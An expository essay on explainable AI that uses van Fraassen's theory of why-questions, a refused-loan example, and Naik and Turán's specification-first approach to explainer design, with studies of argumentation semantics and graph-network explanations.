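# Eliciting what a user counts as a good explanation

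## What is a person asking for when they ask why?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for telling people why a computer system gave a particular output. Some people who ask why want the cause of the output, some want the rule behind it, and others want an argument that it was right or an account of what it is for. An explanation of the wrong kind can be true and detailed but useless to the person who asked. Elicitation is any procedure for getting information that people have not stated in usable form. Designers of explanations would like to elicit what the user counts as an answer.

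Aristotle sorted answers to why-questions into four types, as Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) recount in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*. These are, roughly: what a thing is made of (the material cause), what form it has (the formal cause), what produced it (the efficient cause) and what it is for (the final cause). The modern analysis closest to the designer's problem is in Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), which treats an explanation as an answer to a question and gives a way of writing down which question it was.

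### One refused loan

Suppose a bank runs every loan application through a statistical model that turns the details on the form into a score. One applicant earns 40,000 a year, owes 18,000 and started her present job fourteen months ago. Her score falls below the cut-off, and the bank turns her down. Why was she refused?

Suppose a model rejects a woman's loan application. An engineer checking the model for faults needs a cause, which is that her debts lowered her score more than anything else on the form. An adviser at the branch, who will see similar customers next week, is better served by a rule, such as that the model rejects everyone who owes more than 40 per cent of a year's income and has held a job for less than two years. A regulator wants a justification. The bank might argue that borrowers with that much debt and so short a work record default too often for it to lend to them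 responsibly. The applicant may only want to know what would have reversed the decision, which is that she would have got the loan with debts of 16,000 or less.

All four answers involve the applicant's debts, but none can replace another. The adviser can use the rule to predict the next refusal, but the rule doesn't give the regulator a reason to think the refusal was fair. The applicant can learn from the cause what the problem is, but not how much debt to pay off.

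Mattioli and colleagues briefly describe existing methods for producing three of these answers. SHAP gives each input a share of the output, using a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about the case that suffices for the model's output, which amounts to a rule. A counterfactual explanation is a change in the inputs that would have switched the output. None of the three supplies a justification, because that depends on facts about lending as well as facts about the model.

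A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow by looking inside it. Some early AI systems were easier to follow. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, ran on explicit rules, and a physician could question it about its reasoning. Most models learned from data offer neither, so designers use post-hoc explanation, meaning explanation after the fact. They leave the model as it is and write a second algorithm, the explainer, to explain its outputs. Often the explainer fits a simpler surrogate model to the original. The LIME method fits a linear model that only has to match the original near one case, so its explanations are local. A global explanation covers the whole model.

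Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes how the explained model reached its output. An explanation can be unfaithful without anyone noticing. A surrogate might attribute the decision to the applicant's debts when the bank's model had relied on her postcode, and she would have no way to tell. Mattioli and colleagues observe that the most popular methods often lack rigorous guarantees. A justification may also be a sound argument about lending but have nothing to do with what the model computed.

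### A question in three parts

Philosophers before van Fraassen disagreed sharply about which of the many factors behind an event should be called its cause. One picked the factor people control most, another a factor outside their control, and a third the factor nobody yet knew about. Van Fraassen thinks Norwood Russell Hanson had already explained the disagreement with the example of a road death. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning.

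Van Fraassen denies that these fit together as four pieces of one long explanation. The planner holds the bad brakes fixed and considers what would have happened with a clear view of the turning, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and considers better brakes. Nobody can do both at once. Van Fraassen argues that an omniscient being would have everything needed to answer any request for an explanation, but that this information would not in itself be an explanation. The same applies to black boxes. If the bank published every number inside its model, it would release the information needed for many answers without answering any of the four people who asked.

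So van Fraassen builds the asker's situation into the question. A why-question $Q$ is a triple:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the proposition the asker wants explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of propositions $\{P_1, \ldots, P_k, \ldots\}$ that contains the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind. $R$ is the relevance relation, which a statement must bear to the topic and the contrast class to count as the kind of reason requested. The words "why $P_k$?" usually leave $X$ and $R$ unstated, so the listener has to infer them from context.

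What counts as a good answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on $X$. If the asker stresses "Adam", they want to know why he, rather than someone else, ate it. If they stress "apple", the alternatives are the other fruits in the garden. If they stress "eat", the alternatives are the other things he could have done with the apple, such as handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good reply when the stress is on "eat" but a poor one when it is on "apple", since any fruit would have satisfied his hunger. Van Fraassen credits the point to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974.

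Changing the contrast class can leave a question without an answer. In van Fraassen's example, a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If she is comparing him with his brothers, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if the question is why he has paresis and the other members of his country club don't, and the conversation has just established that they all had untreated syphilis too, the respondent has no answer. The refused applicant could likewise be asking why the bank refused her instead of approving her, why it refused her instead of offering a smaller sum, or why it refused her but approved her brother.

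The relevance relation can change while the contrast class stays the same. In van Fraassen's example, adapted from Aristotle, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. Most people will find this impudent, because the father presumably wanted something like "we are expecting company". But if the two are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit that bypasses the switch, the son's reply is what he needs. In both cases the question is why the light is on rather than off, but a person's intentions count as a reason in the first case and the state of the wiring does in the second.

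As with the porch light, an engineer, an adviser, a regulator and the applicant can all ask why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, with the same $P_k$ and the same $X$, but each needs a different reply because each has a different $R$. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, quote a list of other values of $R$, ranging from causal factors and justifications to purposes, motives and functions, and propose that a designer should obtain $R$ from the user before building an explainer. A user's reasoning standard, the kind of inference or evidence she accepts as linking a reason to a result, is one way of filling in $R$.

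The two parts are harder to separate in practice than in the notation. Van Fraassen notes that one person might want both the circumstances that led Adam to take the apple rather than a pear (Eve offered him an apple) and the motives that led him to eat it rather than refuse it. Here the kind of reason wanted changes with the contrast. Someone trying to discover a user's $R$ therefore has to ask about it relative to a stated $X$.

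Philosophers have accepted one of the two parts more readily than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, traditional theorists can grant that a person's interests select the topic and the contrast class, since this only specifies more exactly what needs explaining. They resist the claim that whether one thing explains another still depends on someone's interests once the topic and contrast class are fixed. Some philosophers also object that van Fraassen puts no limits on what $R$ may be.

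His best-known illustration has drawn a narrower objection. A tower's height explains the length of its shadow. In van Fraassen's story, the owner built the tower so high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover a certain terrace, so the shadow's length seems to explain the tower's height. Critics reply that the owner's desire for a long shadow is the real cause, or that the story gives the tower's function and not a cause. This may well defeat van Fraassen's claim about causal explanation, but it matters little to a designer, because someone who wants a function instead of a cause is asking with a different $R$.

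### When "because A" is an answer

Van Fraassen uses this triple to define a direct answer, which has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". It asserts that $P_k$ is true, that the other members of $X$ are false and that $A$ is true, and it counts as a direct answer only if $A$ bears $R$ to $\langle P_k, X \rangle$. The word "because" indicates that $A$ is of the kind requested and adds no further causal claim.

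Van Fraassen deliberately makes the definition easy to satisfy. If someone asks for the events that led up to a conductor's warping, then human error, moisture in the switches and even a witch's spell are all relevant, because whether they are true is checked later. The relation can also exclude a true statement. If someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven, he might say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". But if he thinks they want a motive, he will say that he had no reason, really, and mention the clatter without a "because".

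A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true, that nothing else in the contrast class is true, and that at least one true statement bears $R$ to the topic and contrast class. When the asker's background knowledge contradicts one of these presuppositions, the proper response is to correct the question. For example, a customer who asks why the bank refused her, when it has only postponed its decision, needs to be told about the postponement.

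*A Contextualized Approach to Biological Explanation* (Boniolo, 2005) applies a slightly modified version of this analysis to biology. Naik and Turán state Boniolo's conditions in a form that suits AI because it makes explicit whose knowledge is involved. The loan example illustrates each term.

| Term | Meaning | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | the whole knowledge base | what anyone knows about the model, the bank and lending |
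| $s$ | the person who asks (Boniolo's "scientist") | the applicant |
| $K_s \subseteq K$ | the background knowledge of $s$ | her finances, her form, the letter of refusal |
| $C_s \subseteq K_s$ | the context, which contains $R$ and possibly other items | the part of her knowledge that bears on this question |
| $P$ and $X$ | the topic and its contrast class | refused; refused or approved |
| $R$ | the relevance relation | "describes a change in her circumstances as enough for approval" |
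| $A$ | the candidate reason | "with debts of 16,000 or less you would have got the loan" |

"Because $A$" is then an answer when three conditions hold:

1. $R(A, \langle P, X \rangle)$ holds, so that $A$ is of the requested kind.
2. $A$ is valid and plausible with respect to $C_s$.
3. $P$ is more valid and plausible with respect to $C_s$ than the other members of $X$.

The statement about her debts meets condition 1 because it describes a change of the right kind. It meets condition 2 because she knows that lenders dislike debt, and condition 3 because she has the letter in her hand. "Your debts pulled the score down further than anything else" would fail condition 1 even if it were true.

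Condition 2 is somewhat suspect when the thing to be explained is a black box. Van Fraassen's respondent asserts that $A$ is true, whereas Boniolo's conditions require that $A$ be plausible to the asker, and Naik and Turán say that no notion of truth is involved. A false story about her debts could therefore pass all three conditions. A true explanation could fail if she found it impossible to believe, for example that the model gave higher scores to forms filled in with capital letters. The conditions don't guarantee faithfulness, so a designer who wants it has to require it separately.

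Placing $R$ inside $C_s$, and so inside $K_s$, also makes the relevance relation part of what the asker already knows. This assumption is encouraging for anyone who hopes to elicit the relation, but interviews with real users might not support it.

### Being an answer and being a good one

$A$ can do its job well without being the right kind of answer. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, discuss Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. A listener who knows what the pills do, but not that the man cannot become pregnant, will find the outcome less surprising after hearing about the pills. The pills still do not explain it, because they played no causal part, so mentioning them does not answer someone who wants a cause.

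Van Fraassen proposes three criteria for grading the statements that qualify, though he says he has rather less confidence in them than in the triple. The first is that $A$ itself should be acceptable or probable given the background knowledge.

Next, $A$ should favour the topic over the other members of the contrast class. The applicant already knows that the bank refused her, so for her the refusal has probability 1 and no answer could make it more probable. Van Fraassen therefore uses only part of the background knowledge, general theory plus some facts that do not imply the outcome, and he admits that neither he nor his predecessors can say much about how to choose that part. Relative to it, a good answer makes the topic more probable compared with its rivals, though the topic's own probability need not rise. His schematic example has a thousand alternatives. Before the answer, $E_1$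 and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the remaining 990 share the rest. After it, $E_1$ has a probability of 0.090 and every rival has about 0.001, so $E_1$ is slightly less probable than before but far more probable than any rival.

Favouring depends on $X$. In the loan example, her debts may strongly favour refusal over approval of the full amount, but hardly favour refusal over the offer of a smaller loan.

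The remaining criterion compares $A$ with other possible answers. A rival may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make $A$ irrelevant. Van Fraassen illustrates the last case with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to the departments that rejected the most applicants. Janet applied and was rejected. Her sex seems relevant until we know that she applied to history, after which it makes no further difference to her chances. Her choice of department "screens off" her sex from the result, so it is a better answer than "she is a woman".

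Suppose the bank refuses more people from the applicant's district than from elsewhere, only because more people there are heavily in debt. Her debts then screen off her address, meaning that once we know her debts, her address doesn't change how likely she is to be refused. If the model had used the address directly, her debts would not screen it off, and an explanation that named only the debts would leave out the effect of her address.

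Van Fraassen qualifies this test. If someone asks why Peter is dead and wants to know the mechanical process that led to the death, "He received a heavy blow on the head" is not a worse answer just because some other sort of fact screens it off. An answer should be compared only with other answers to the same question, so explanations can be ranked only once $R$ is settled. He also doubts that it is useful to reduce the criteria to a single number.

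An explanation's grade also depends on the listener. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Alice comes back tanned and Bob asks why. "I was just in Rome" is a good explanation for him unless he already knows that she was there or that it rained there all week. In their theory, what the listener knows is central, and "because" communicates a relation of dependence, typically a causal one, so $R$ can vary much less than van Fraassen allows.

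We can partly choose how much of an asker's wish to put in $R$ and how much in the grading. Suppose the bank's model gives older people higher scores, and the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan had she been born ten years earlier. This is an answer under the $R$ in the table, because it describes a change in her circumstances as enough for approval. It may also be true, strongly favour refusal and have no rival that screens it off, but she cannot act on it. Van Fraassen's criteria do not include usefulness, but he allows a demanding $R$, such as "a motive strong enough to account for murder", so the applicant's could be "a change that I could make within a year". If she has told an interviewer only that she wants to know what would have changed the decision, the interviewer does not yet know her relevance relation.

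## What would a designer do with a specification of the explanation wanted?

Designers of explainers usually start by choosing a form of explanation, such as a decision tree or a linear model, that people are supposed to find readable, and then work out how to fit it to the black box. Naik and Turán propose that the designer instead first obtain a specification, meaning a statement of the user's relevance relation precise enough to design an algorithm that meets it, and then decide what sort of object an explanation should be.

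The order matters to the refused loan applicant, who wants to know what she could change within a year that would have got her the loan. A decision tree fitted to the bank's model might place her among applicants who owe more than 40 per cent of their income and are under 35. The tree could be easy for her to read and match the model well, but the nearest branch that ends in approval might apply only to older applicants. A designer who started from her request would search the changes she could make in a year, with or without a tree, and report the smallest one that flips the decision.

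### The black box, the relation and the missing explainer

Naik and Turán's scheme has three parts. $N$ is the black box, a neural or Bayesian network that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. $R$ is the user's notion of an explanation. $E$ is the explainer, which takes $N$ and $x$ and returns an explanation, $\mathrm{expl}(N,x)$. In their diagram $E$ carries a question mark, because it is the part that the designer has to invent. If $X$ contains $f(x)$ and everything else that $N$ could have returned, the requirement on $E$ is

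$$R\big(\mathrm{expl}(N,x),\ \langle f(x), X\rangle\big)$$

Naik and Turán use this simple contrast ("why $f(x)$ and not something else") but say the scheme could also take a narrower contrast class.

The user supplies the specification $R$, with help from psychology, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. Naik and Turán think this task is somewhat different from eliciting preferences. The designer then builds the explainer $E$ or shows that it can't be built. An explainer may be impossible because the model doesn't contain the necessary information, as with the regulator's request for a justification, or because the computation would take too long.

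Naik and Turán admit that leaving $R$ to the user postpones the difficulty. They hope that doing so will separate two hard problems, opening the black box and putting its contents into a form that people understand. An explanation has to be both accurate and comprehensible, and they argue that comprehensibility is guaranteed because a relation supplied by the user is by definition comprehensible to her. That argument seems hasty, since a chemist may agree that she wants a certain kind of diagram and still be unable to read one with 4,000 lines. $R$ would also have to limit the diagram's size, and she may not think of that until she has seen a bad example.

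Designers can use the specification before $N$ is finished. They can choose the architecture of $N$ with $R$ in mind, train the model and its explanations together, or learn a model of the requested kind directly instead of using a black box.

The proposal also changes how one would test an explainer. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim describe functionally grounded evaluation, which uses no human subjects. Researchers instead score the explainer on a formal property that serves as a proxy for quality, such as being a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this method is most appropriate once someone has validated the proxy, and they say the main difficulty is choosing one. A specification would be a proxy that came from the application's user.

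Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest building a matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. They conjecture that a few hidden factors would account for the entries, including the user's expertise and whether the task needs a local or a global explanation. Naik and Turán would elicit those factors at the start and use them to guide the design.

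### Arguments drawn from a Bayesian network

Their first example uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The diagram is a readable picture of which variables depend on which, but the calculation from evidence to conclusion is much harder to follow. Lawyers and judges are more familiar with arguments, so *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) translates the calculation into arguments. In the scheme's terms, $N$ is the network, $x$ is the evidence, $R$ is "supports the conclusion by an argument", and $E$ is the paper's algorithm.

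They illustrate it with a simple criminal case. The suspect has a motive with probability 0.05. He commits the crime with probability 0.5 if he has a motive and 0.01 if he doesn't. A psychologist reports a motive 60 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. One suspect in a hundred has an identical twin. The DNA from the scene is certain to match the suspect's if he is guilty or has a twin, and otherwise matches one time in a million.

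The algorithm first builds a support graph, which lists everything that could bear on the crime. Starting from the crime, it adds the motive (a cause of the crime), the DNA match (an effect of it) and the twin (another cause of the match). It then adds the psychologist's report as support for the motive. It doesn't add the twin as support for the DNA match, because that would allow the argument that the suspect has a twin, so the DNA would match, so he is guilty. Once we know of the match, a twin makes his guilt less likely. To block such arguments, the algorithm keeps a list of forbidden variables for each branch.

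The second phase adds the evidence. Suppose the psychologist reports a motive and the DNA matches. The algorithm discards the variables with no evidence behind them, and for each one that remains it compares the two possible outcomes and keeps the stronger. One measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence $e$ is if the hypothesis $H$ is true than if it is false:

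$$\frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \text{not } H)}$$

For the motive, this ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6. For the crime, Timmer and colleagues' tables give a ratio of about 409, which raises the odds of guilt from about 1:28 to about 15:1. The resulting argument is that the report shows a motive, which together with the DNA match shows guilt.

The argument leaves out the twin because there is no evidence about one. But on these figures, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility of a twin, since an innocent suspect whose DNA matches almost certainly has one. The argument may satisfy a prosecutor who asks why the network points to guilt, but defence counsel who asks the same question to find out what could make the conclusion wrong has a different $R$ and needs another explainer.

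Even "an argument" is too loose a specification. Timmer and colleagues apply the method to a real civil case in which a car skidded and crashed. The passenger said the driver had been speeding, and the driver said the passenger, who was drunk, had pulled the handbrake. The network has eleven variables, six of them observed. The evidence favours "not speeding" by a likelihood ratio of only 2.8, but the odds after taking account of the evidence are about 280,000 to 1, because the prior probability of speeding in the network was 0.00001.

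The two measures also give different results for an intermediate step. By likelihood ratio, the evidence slightly favours the claim that the driver lost control (1.25), so the argument includes this claim even though it remains very improbable. By the odds, the argument includes the opposite claim, that he did not lose control. A judge would need the likelihood ratios to see how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and the odds to decide whether to believe it. Timmer and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, so someone would have to ask the judge which of these they want to know.

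The arguments are also unusual in that each contains the reasons on both sides, because a probability calculation combines all the evidence at once. The conclusion holds "because or despite" those reasons. For instance, an argument might conclude that the suspect was at the scene because the DNA matches, despite a witness who put him elsewhere. If the odds measure the arguments' strength, the arguments that survive always conclude the outcome with the highest probability in the network, which is a fairly strong guarantee of faithfulness. The method handles only variables with two values, and Timmer and colleagues did not test it with lawyers.

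### Do people accept the arguments that the theory accepts?

To use arguments as the relation, the designer needs a rule for which arguments to accept when some conflict. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 form of argumentation theory, each argument is a point and each attack by one argument on another is an arrow. A semantics is a rule that assigns each argument a status based on the arrows. Timmer and colleagues use grounded semantics, which is cautious. It accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects the arguments those attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. Any remaining arguments are undecided.

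Naik and Turán regard experiments on argumentation as part of eliciting $R$. The evidence on how well grounded semantics matches people is mixed, though they call the semantics "not a particularly good match."

The clearest case against grounded semantics comes from Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*. They gave 130 students in Luxembourg short sets of arguments to accept, reject or mark as undecided. The students judged alone, then discussed the set in small groups, then judged again, and only the last judgment counted. One set runs roughly as follows:

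- **A:** An encyclopaedia from 1972 says that amylase is an enzyme, so this specimen is an enzyme.
- **B:** An article from 2006 found that amylase is not an enzyme.
- **C:** A Harvard study corrects the 2006 article and concludes that amylase is an active enzyme.
- **D:** An Oxford study corrects the 2006 article and concludes that amylase is an inactive enzyme.

C and D attack each other, and both attack B, which attacks A. Grounded semantics provides no basis for choosing between C and D, so it doesn't reject B, and all four arguments stay undecided. The students reasoned that whichever laboratory is right, the 2006 article is wrong, so A stands. Everyone who saw a scientific version like this one accepted A and rejected B. For A and B, grounded semantics correctly predicted 0 per cent of the judgments in the scientific versions, 2.5 per cent in versions about a calculating tool and 27.5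 per cent in versions about news reports. Preferred semantics finds every largest set of arguments that can defend itself against attack, and accepts an argument if it belongs to all of them. It correctly predicted 100, 97.5 and 67.5 per cent of the judgments, respectively.

Preferred semantics also did badly when three arguments attacked one another in a circle. In that case it gives the same result as grounded semantics, and both predicted only 12 per cent of the disputed judgments by 25 students. A rule called CF2, which treats each such circle as a unit and picks as many arguments from it as possible without picking two that conflict, predicted 56 per cent, and no rule predicted the other 32 per cent.

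The results changed when the puzzles got harder. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes a test of 61 students on twelve sets of three to eight arguments, in which islanders accuse one another of lying about buried treasure. Grounded semantics predicted 75.0 per cent of the answers and CF2 75.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other four rules predicted between 63 and 68 per cent.

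Part of the reason is that grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" at any sign of doubt would agree with it almost every time. After setting aside 12 students whose answers were often incoherent, Cramer and Guillaume counted 22 who answered this way and 27 who did not. For the 27, CF2 was clearly the best predictor, at 80 per cent against 73 for grounded semantics. They suspect that the more complex sets led people to use the easy strategy, but they did not test this.

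So the students did not share one standard, and a person's standard may depend on how tired or rushed she is. *SCF2* (2019) proposes a new semantics meant to fit human judgments better, and cites the same two experiments in support. Even with a rule that fits people better on average, a designer wouldn't know which of the two groups a given user belongs to.

People also bring in what they know of the subject. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, recruited 366 people online, of whom 199 failed an English test and 6 dropped out. Each of the remaining 161 read one of eight short texts in which speakers AAA and BBB disagree. The four base texts give a reason to trust BBB more, and the theory they were testing, a legal reasoning system by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, supports BBB. Each extended text adds an argument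 that undermines BBB's advantage, and the theory then implies that the reader can't decide.

| Subject | Base text: sided with BBB, as predicted | Extended text: could not decide, as predicted | Extended text: sided with AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50.0% | 63.2% | 15.8% |
| Political debate | 63.2% | 68.4% | 21.1% |
| Buying a used car | 68.2% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Romance | 68.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |

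The theory correctly predicts the most common answer in seven of the eight texts, and its cautious rule works much like grounded semantics. The exception is the romance text, but that text also undermines BBB in a different logical way from the others, so the subject may not be the cause. Each text had only about twenty readers, so no single figure is very secure. The weather and car texts better isolate the effect of subject because they have the same logical form. In the base versions, 45 per cent of readers couldn't decide about the weather, against 32 per cent for the car, and most of the undecided weather readers gave reasons to do with weather, such as that forecasts are always unreliable. A specification that covers only the pattern of attacks would leave out such implicit knowledge, which Cerutti and colleagues conclude designers must take into account.

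In all such experiments, readers may see different attacks between the arguments than the experimenters intended, and their answers then reveal little about which semantics they use. When Cramer and Guillaume showed new readers the simpler sets of arguments that Rahwan and colleagues (2010) had tested, only 17 per cent of students and 44 per cent of specialists saw a one-way attack where Rahwan and colleagues had meant one. Most thought that the two arguments attacked each other. *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017) calls the early evidence that formal models capture human argument inconclusive, and adds that people often need significant training to use diagrams of arguments.

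These findings probably count less against Timmer and colleagues' explainer than Naik and Turán suggest. The semantics disagree when arguments attack one another and none of them wins, but in Timmer and colleagues' method the measure of strength settles every such conflict unless the two sides tie exactly. An argument that takes the weaker outcome at any step loses to an argument for the stronger outcome, which nothing defeats. Timmer and colleagues prove that grounded semantics then accepts exactly the undefeated arguments, and if there are no ties, preferred semantics and CF2 would accept the same ones. People may well dislike arguments that merge both sides, but these experiments didn't test that.

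Some later work has tested arguments of this sort with users. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) measures the strength of each statistical link in an argument, whereas Timmer and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence behind a conclusion. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, also address when an explainer should present two arguments together and when separately. In a medical evaluation, users judged their explanations significantly more useful for understanding the network's reasoning than those of an existing method. This is encouraging for including arguments among the explanations users can choose from, though these users compared finished explanations and hadn't said beforehand what they wanted.

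### A graph that no small piece explains

Naik and Turán's second example is about graph neural networks, which take a graph (points, or vertices, joined by edges) as input and repeatedly update the numbers at each vertex using those of its neighbours. Chemists use them to classify molecules, with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges. An existing method, GNNExplainer, explains a classification by finding a subgraph of limited size and some features of its vertices that together carry a lot of information about the output. Its designers have in effect fixed $R$ as "is a small part of the graph". This suits a chemist who suspects that one group of atoms makes a molecule toxic.

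It doesn't suit every property. The radius of a graph is the smallest number $r$ such that some vertex is within $r$ steps of every other vertex. Suppose a network has learned to accept graphs with a radius of at most 2, and we want to explain why it accepted a graph shown by Naik and Turán, which has 10 vertices, 15 edges and a radius of exactly 2.

No small piece of the graph can answer this, because the radius depends on every vertex. If you attach a chain of five new vertices to one vertex of the graph, any four or five of the original vertices and the edges among them stay the same. But the far end of the chain is five steps from where it joins, and no vertex can be within two steps of both, so the radius is now at least 3 and the answer is no.

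Naik and Turán want the explanation to be a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. Their tree starts at vertex 1 and reaches every other vertex within two steps. It uses nine of the graph's fifteen edges, the number in any spanning tree on ten vertices. Anyone can check it by counting steps, and it is sufficient because adding the other six edges back cannot lengthen any distance. The explanation has to grow with the graph, so a fixed limit on its size would rule it out for large enough graphs.

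To find the tree, Naik and Turán use GNNExplainer, which weights each edge by its importance to the classification. They replace the method's last stage, which cleans up the weighted graph, with one written for a scientist who cares about the radius. The change is small, and the computation stays efficient.

Such a tree is evidence about the network only to the extent that the heavily weighted edges form it without much help from the clean-up. Every graph that the network correctly accepts contains one, whatever features the network used. If the network had learned that graphs with many edges usually have a small radius, a procedure that looks for a spanning tree could still find one. Naik and Turán used idealised artificial data, and they say that further work is needed to find out how robust the explanations are when the classification depends on more than the radius. Their experiments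 were still in progress, and they report one graph.

### Menus for scientists

Asking a chemist to "state your relevance relation" is unlikely to produce a useful answer. Naik and Turán suggest that the designer prepare a menu of the kinds of explanation a field uses, after working out which of them a computer can produce.

Chemistry already has something close to a notation for the menu. Query languages such as SMILES, SMARTS and CSRML describe properties of molecules in a form a computer can process. Naik and Turán propose that a scientist could specify $R$ by choosing a class of queries once. The explainer then picks a query from that class for each molecule. If she chooses "contains a certain substructure", the explainer has to find the substructure. If she also allows combinations with "and", "or" and "not", it may report that the molecule contains one group and lacks another. Richer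 classes could allow counting, or require two copies of a group that lie far apart.

In biology the choices vary more, and some aren't causal. A biologist may want to know what an organ does, or how it evolved. Boniolo drew up a taxonomy of relevance relations for biology, in which the biological context governs which explanatory model a biologist uses. Boniolo and Campaner (2022), in *The logic of explanation in molecular biology*, later proposed a more formal account for molecular pathways, built from empirical generalisations and non-classical deductions. A relation of that kind should appeal to a designer, because a program may be able to check whether a deduction is valid, but it is hard to see how it would check whether an explanation "makes the mechanism clear".

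Philosophers can also collect relations from what scientists write. Overton, in *"Explain" in scientific discourse* (2013), searched 781 articles from one year of the journal *Science* for "explain" and related words, and used random samples to develop and test a classification of explanations. As Naik and Turán summarise his theory, the five categories are theory, model, kind, entity and data, and each pair of categories has a core relation that an explanation linking them relies on. A designer could therefore ask a scientist what sort of thing she wants explained and what sort of thing should explain it, which are both fairly easy questions, and then look up the relation.

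Malaterre and colleagues have since traced 61 notions, such as theory, model and mechanism, through 73,771 biological and biomedical articles, which they split by subdiscipline to see how much context matters. *Emerging categories in scientific explanations* (2025) presents explanatory sentences from biotechnology and biophysics papers, sorted into categories derived from the sentences themselves. Both are good sources for a menu. But they record what authors offer their readers, and a scientist puzzled by a neural network may want something that journal articles don't contain. Other researchers have interviewed biologists directly.

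### When the specification is too hard to meet

Naik and Turán recommend the approach for science, medicine and forensics, but don't expect it to work everywhere. They say that users in those fields already have a rough idea of what an explanation is and can refine it in discussion with the designer, that the model usually assists an expert instead of making the decision itself, and that people have less reason to game it. The loan applicant has none of these advantages. She may never have thought about what kind of reason she wants, and the bank may worry that she will use the explanation to make her next application look stronger than it is.

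Even a perfectly clear $R$ may be impossible to satisfy. Naik and Turán cite Ingo Wegener's 1994 result about Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a yes or a no. If factoring large numbers is as hard as most people believe, no way of storing such functions can both hold a version of multiplication in a reasonable amount of space and perform certain operations on it quickly. Multiplication is easy to compute, so a black box could be small and fast while every explanation of the kind the user asked for was either enormous or too slow to use, and no design of $E$ would help.

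Naik and Turán suggest settling for approximate explanations in such cases because learned models contain errors anyway. This is reasonable if the user agrees to it. The explanation's errors needn't coincide with the model's, though, so an approximate explanation can be wrong about a case that the model got right. The user would have to add to the specification how much of this kind of error she can tolerate.

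Sometimes it is enough to look at $N$. Timmer and colleagues show that the support graph for a Bayesian network with $n$ variables has at most $n \cdot 2^n$ nodes, which for eleven variables is 22,528. But if the network has no loops, ignoring the direction of its arrows, the support graph has exactly $n$ nodes. The skidding-car network has no such loops, so its support graph has eleven nodes. A lawyer's request for arguments may therefore be easy to meet for one network and hopeless for another, and the designer can't tell her which until he has seen the network.

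## If users set the standard, can anything count as an explanation?

Van Fraassen's definition of a why-question leaves the relevance relation $R$ open, and Naik and Turán let the user specify it. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argue that this openness is a serious fault because it leads to an "anything goes" theory, in which almost any truth can explain almost any other.

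### Paris and the refused loan

The barest form of the argument comes from Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. Take two true statements that have nothing to do with each other. Let $A$ be "Paris is the capital of France" and $B$ be "the bank refused the loan". Then choose the contrast class and the relevance relation as follows:

$$X = \{B,\ \text{not } B\} \qquad R = \{\langle A, \langle B, X\rangle\rangle\}$$

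This $R$ holds between the statement about Paris and the refusal, and between nothing else. In logic a relation is a set of pairs, so a set with one pair is allowed. The question "why $B$?" now meets all of van Fraassen's conditions, because the bank refused, it didn't also approve, and a true statement bears $R$ to the topic. So "because Paris is the capital of France" is the only direct answer. Grading the answers doesn't help much, since van Fraassen compares an answer only with other answers to the same question.

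In Kitcher and Salmon's own example, $R$ is astral influence, a relation that some people believe in. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date that year. The answer is a true description of the positions of the stars and planets, from which astrological theory may predict the death. Kitcher and Salmon think that we should reject the question but that van Fraassen can't. According to *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993), Kitcher and Salmon add that he can't fault the answer either, because it is consistent with everything else we know.

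A designer would prove very little by meeting the specification. A bank could define $R$ as "is the horoscope of", send every refused applicant her horoscope, and claim that its explainer works.

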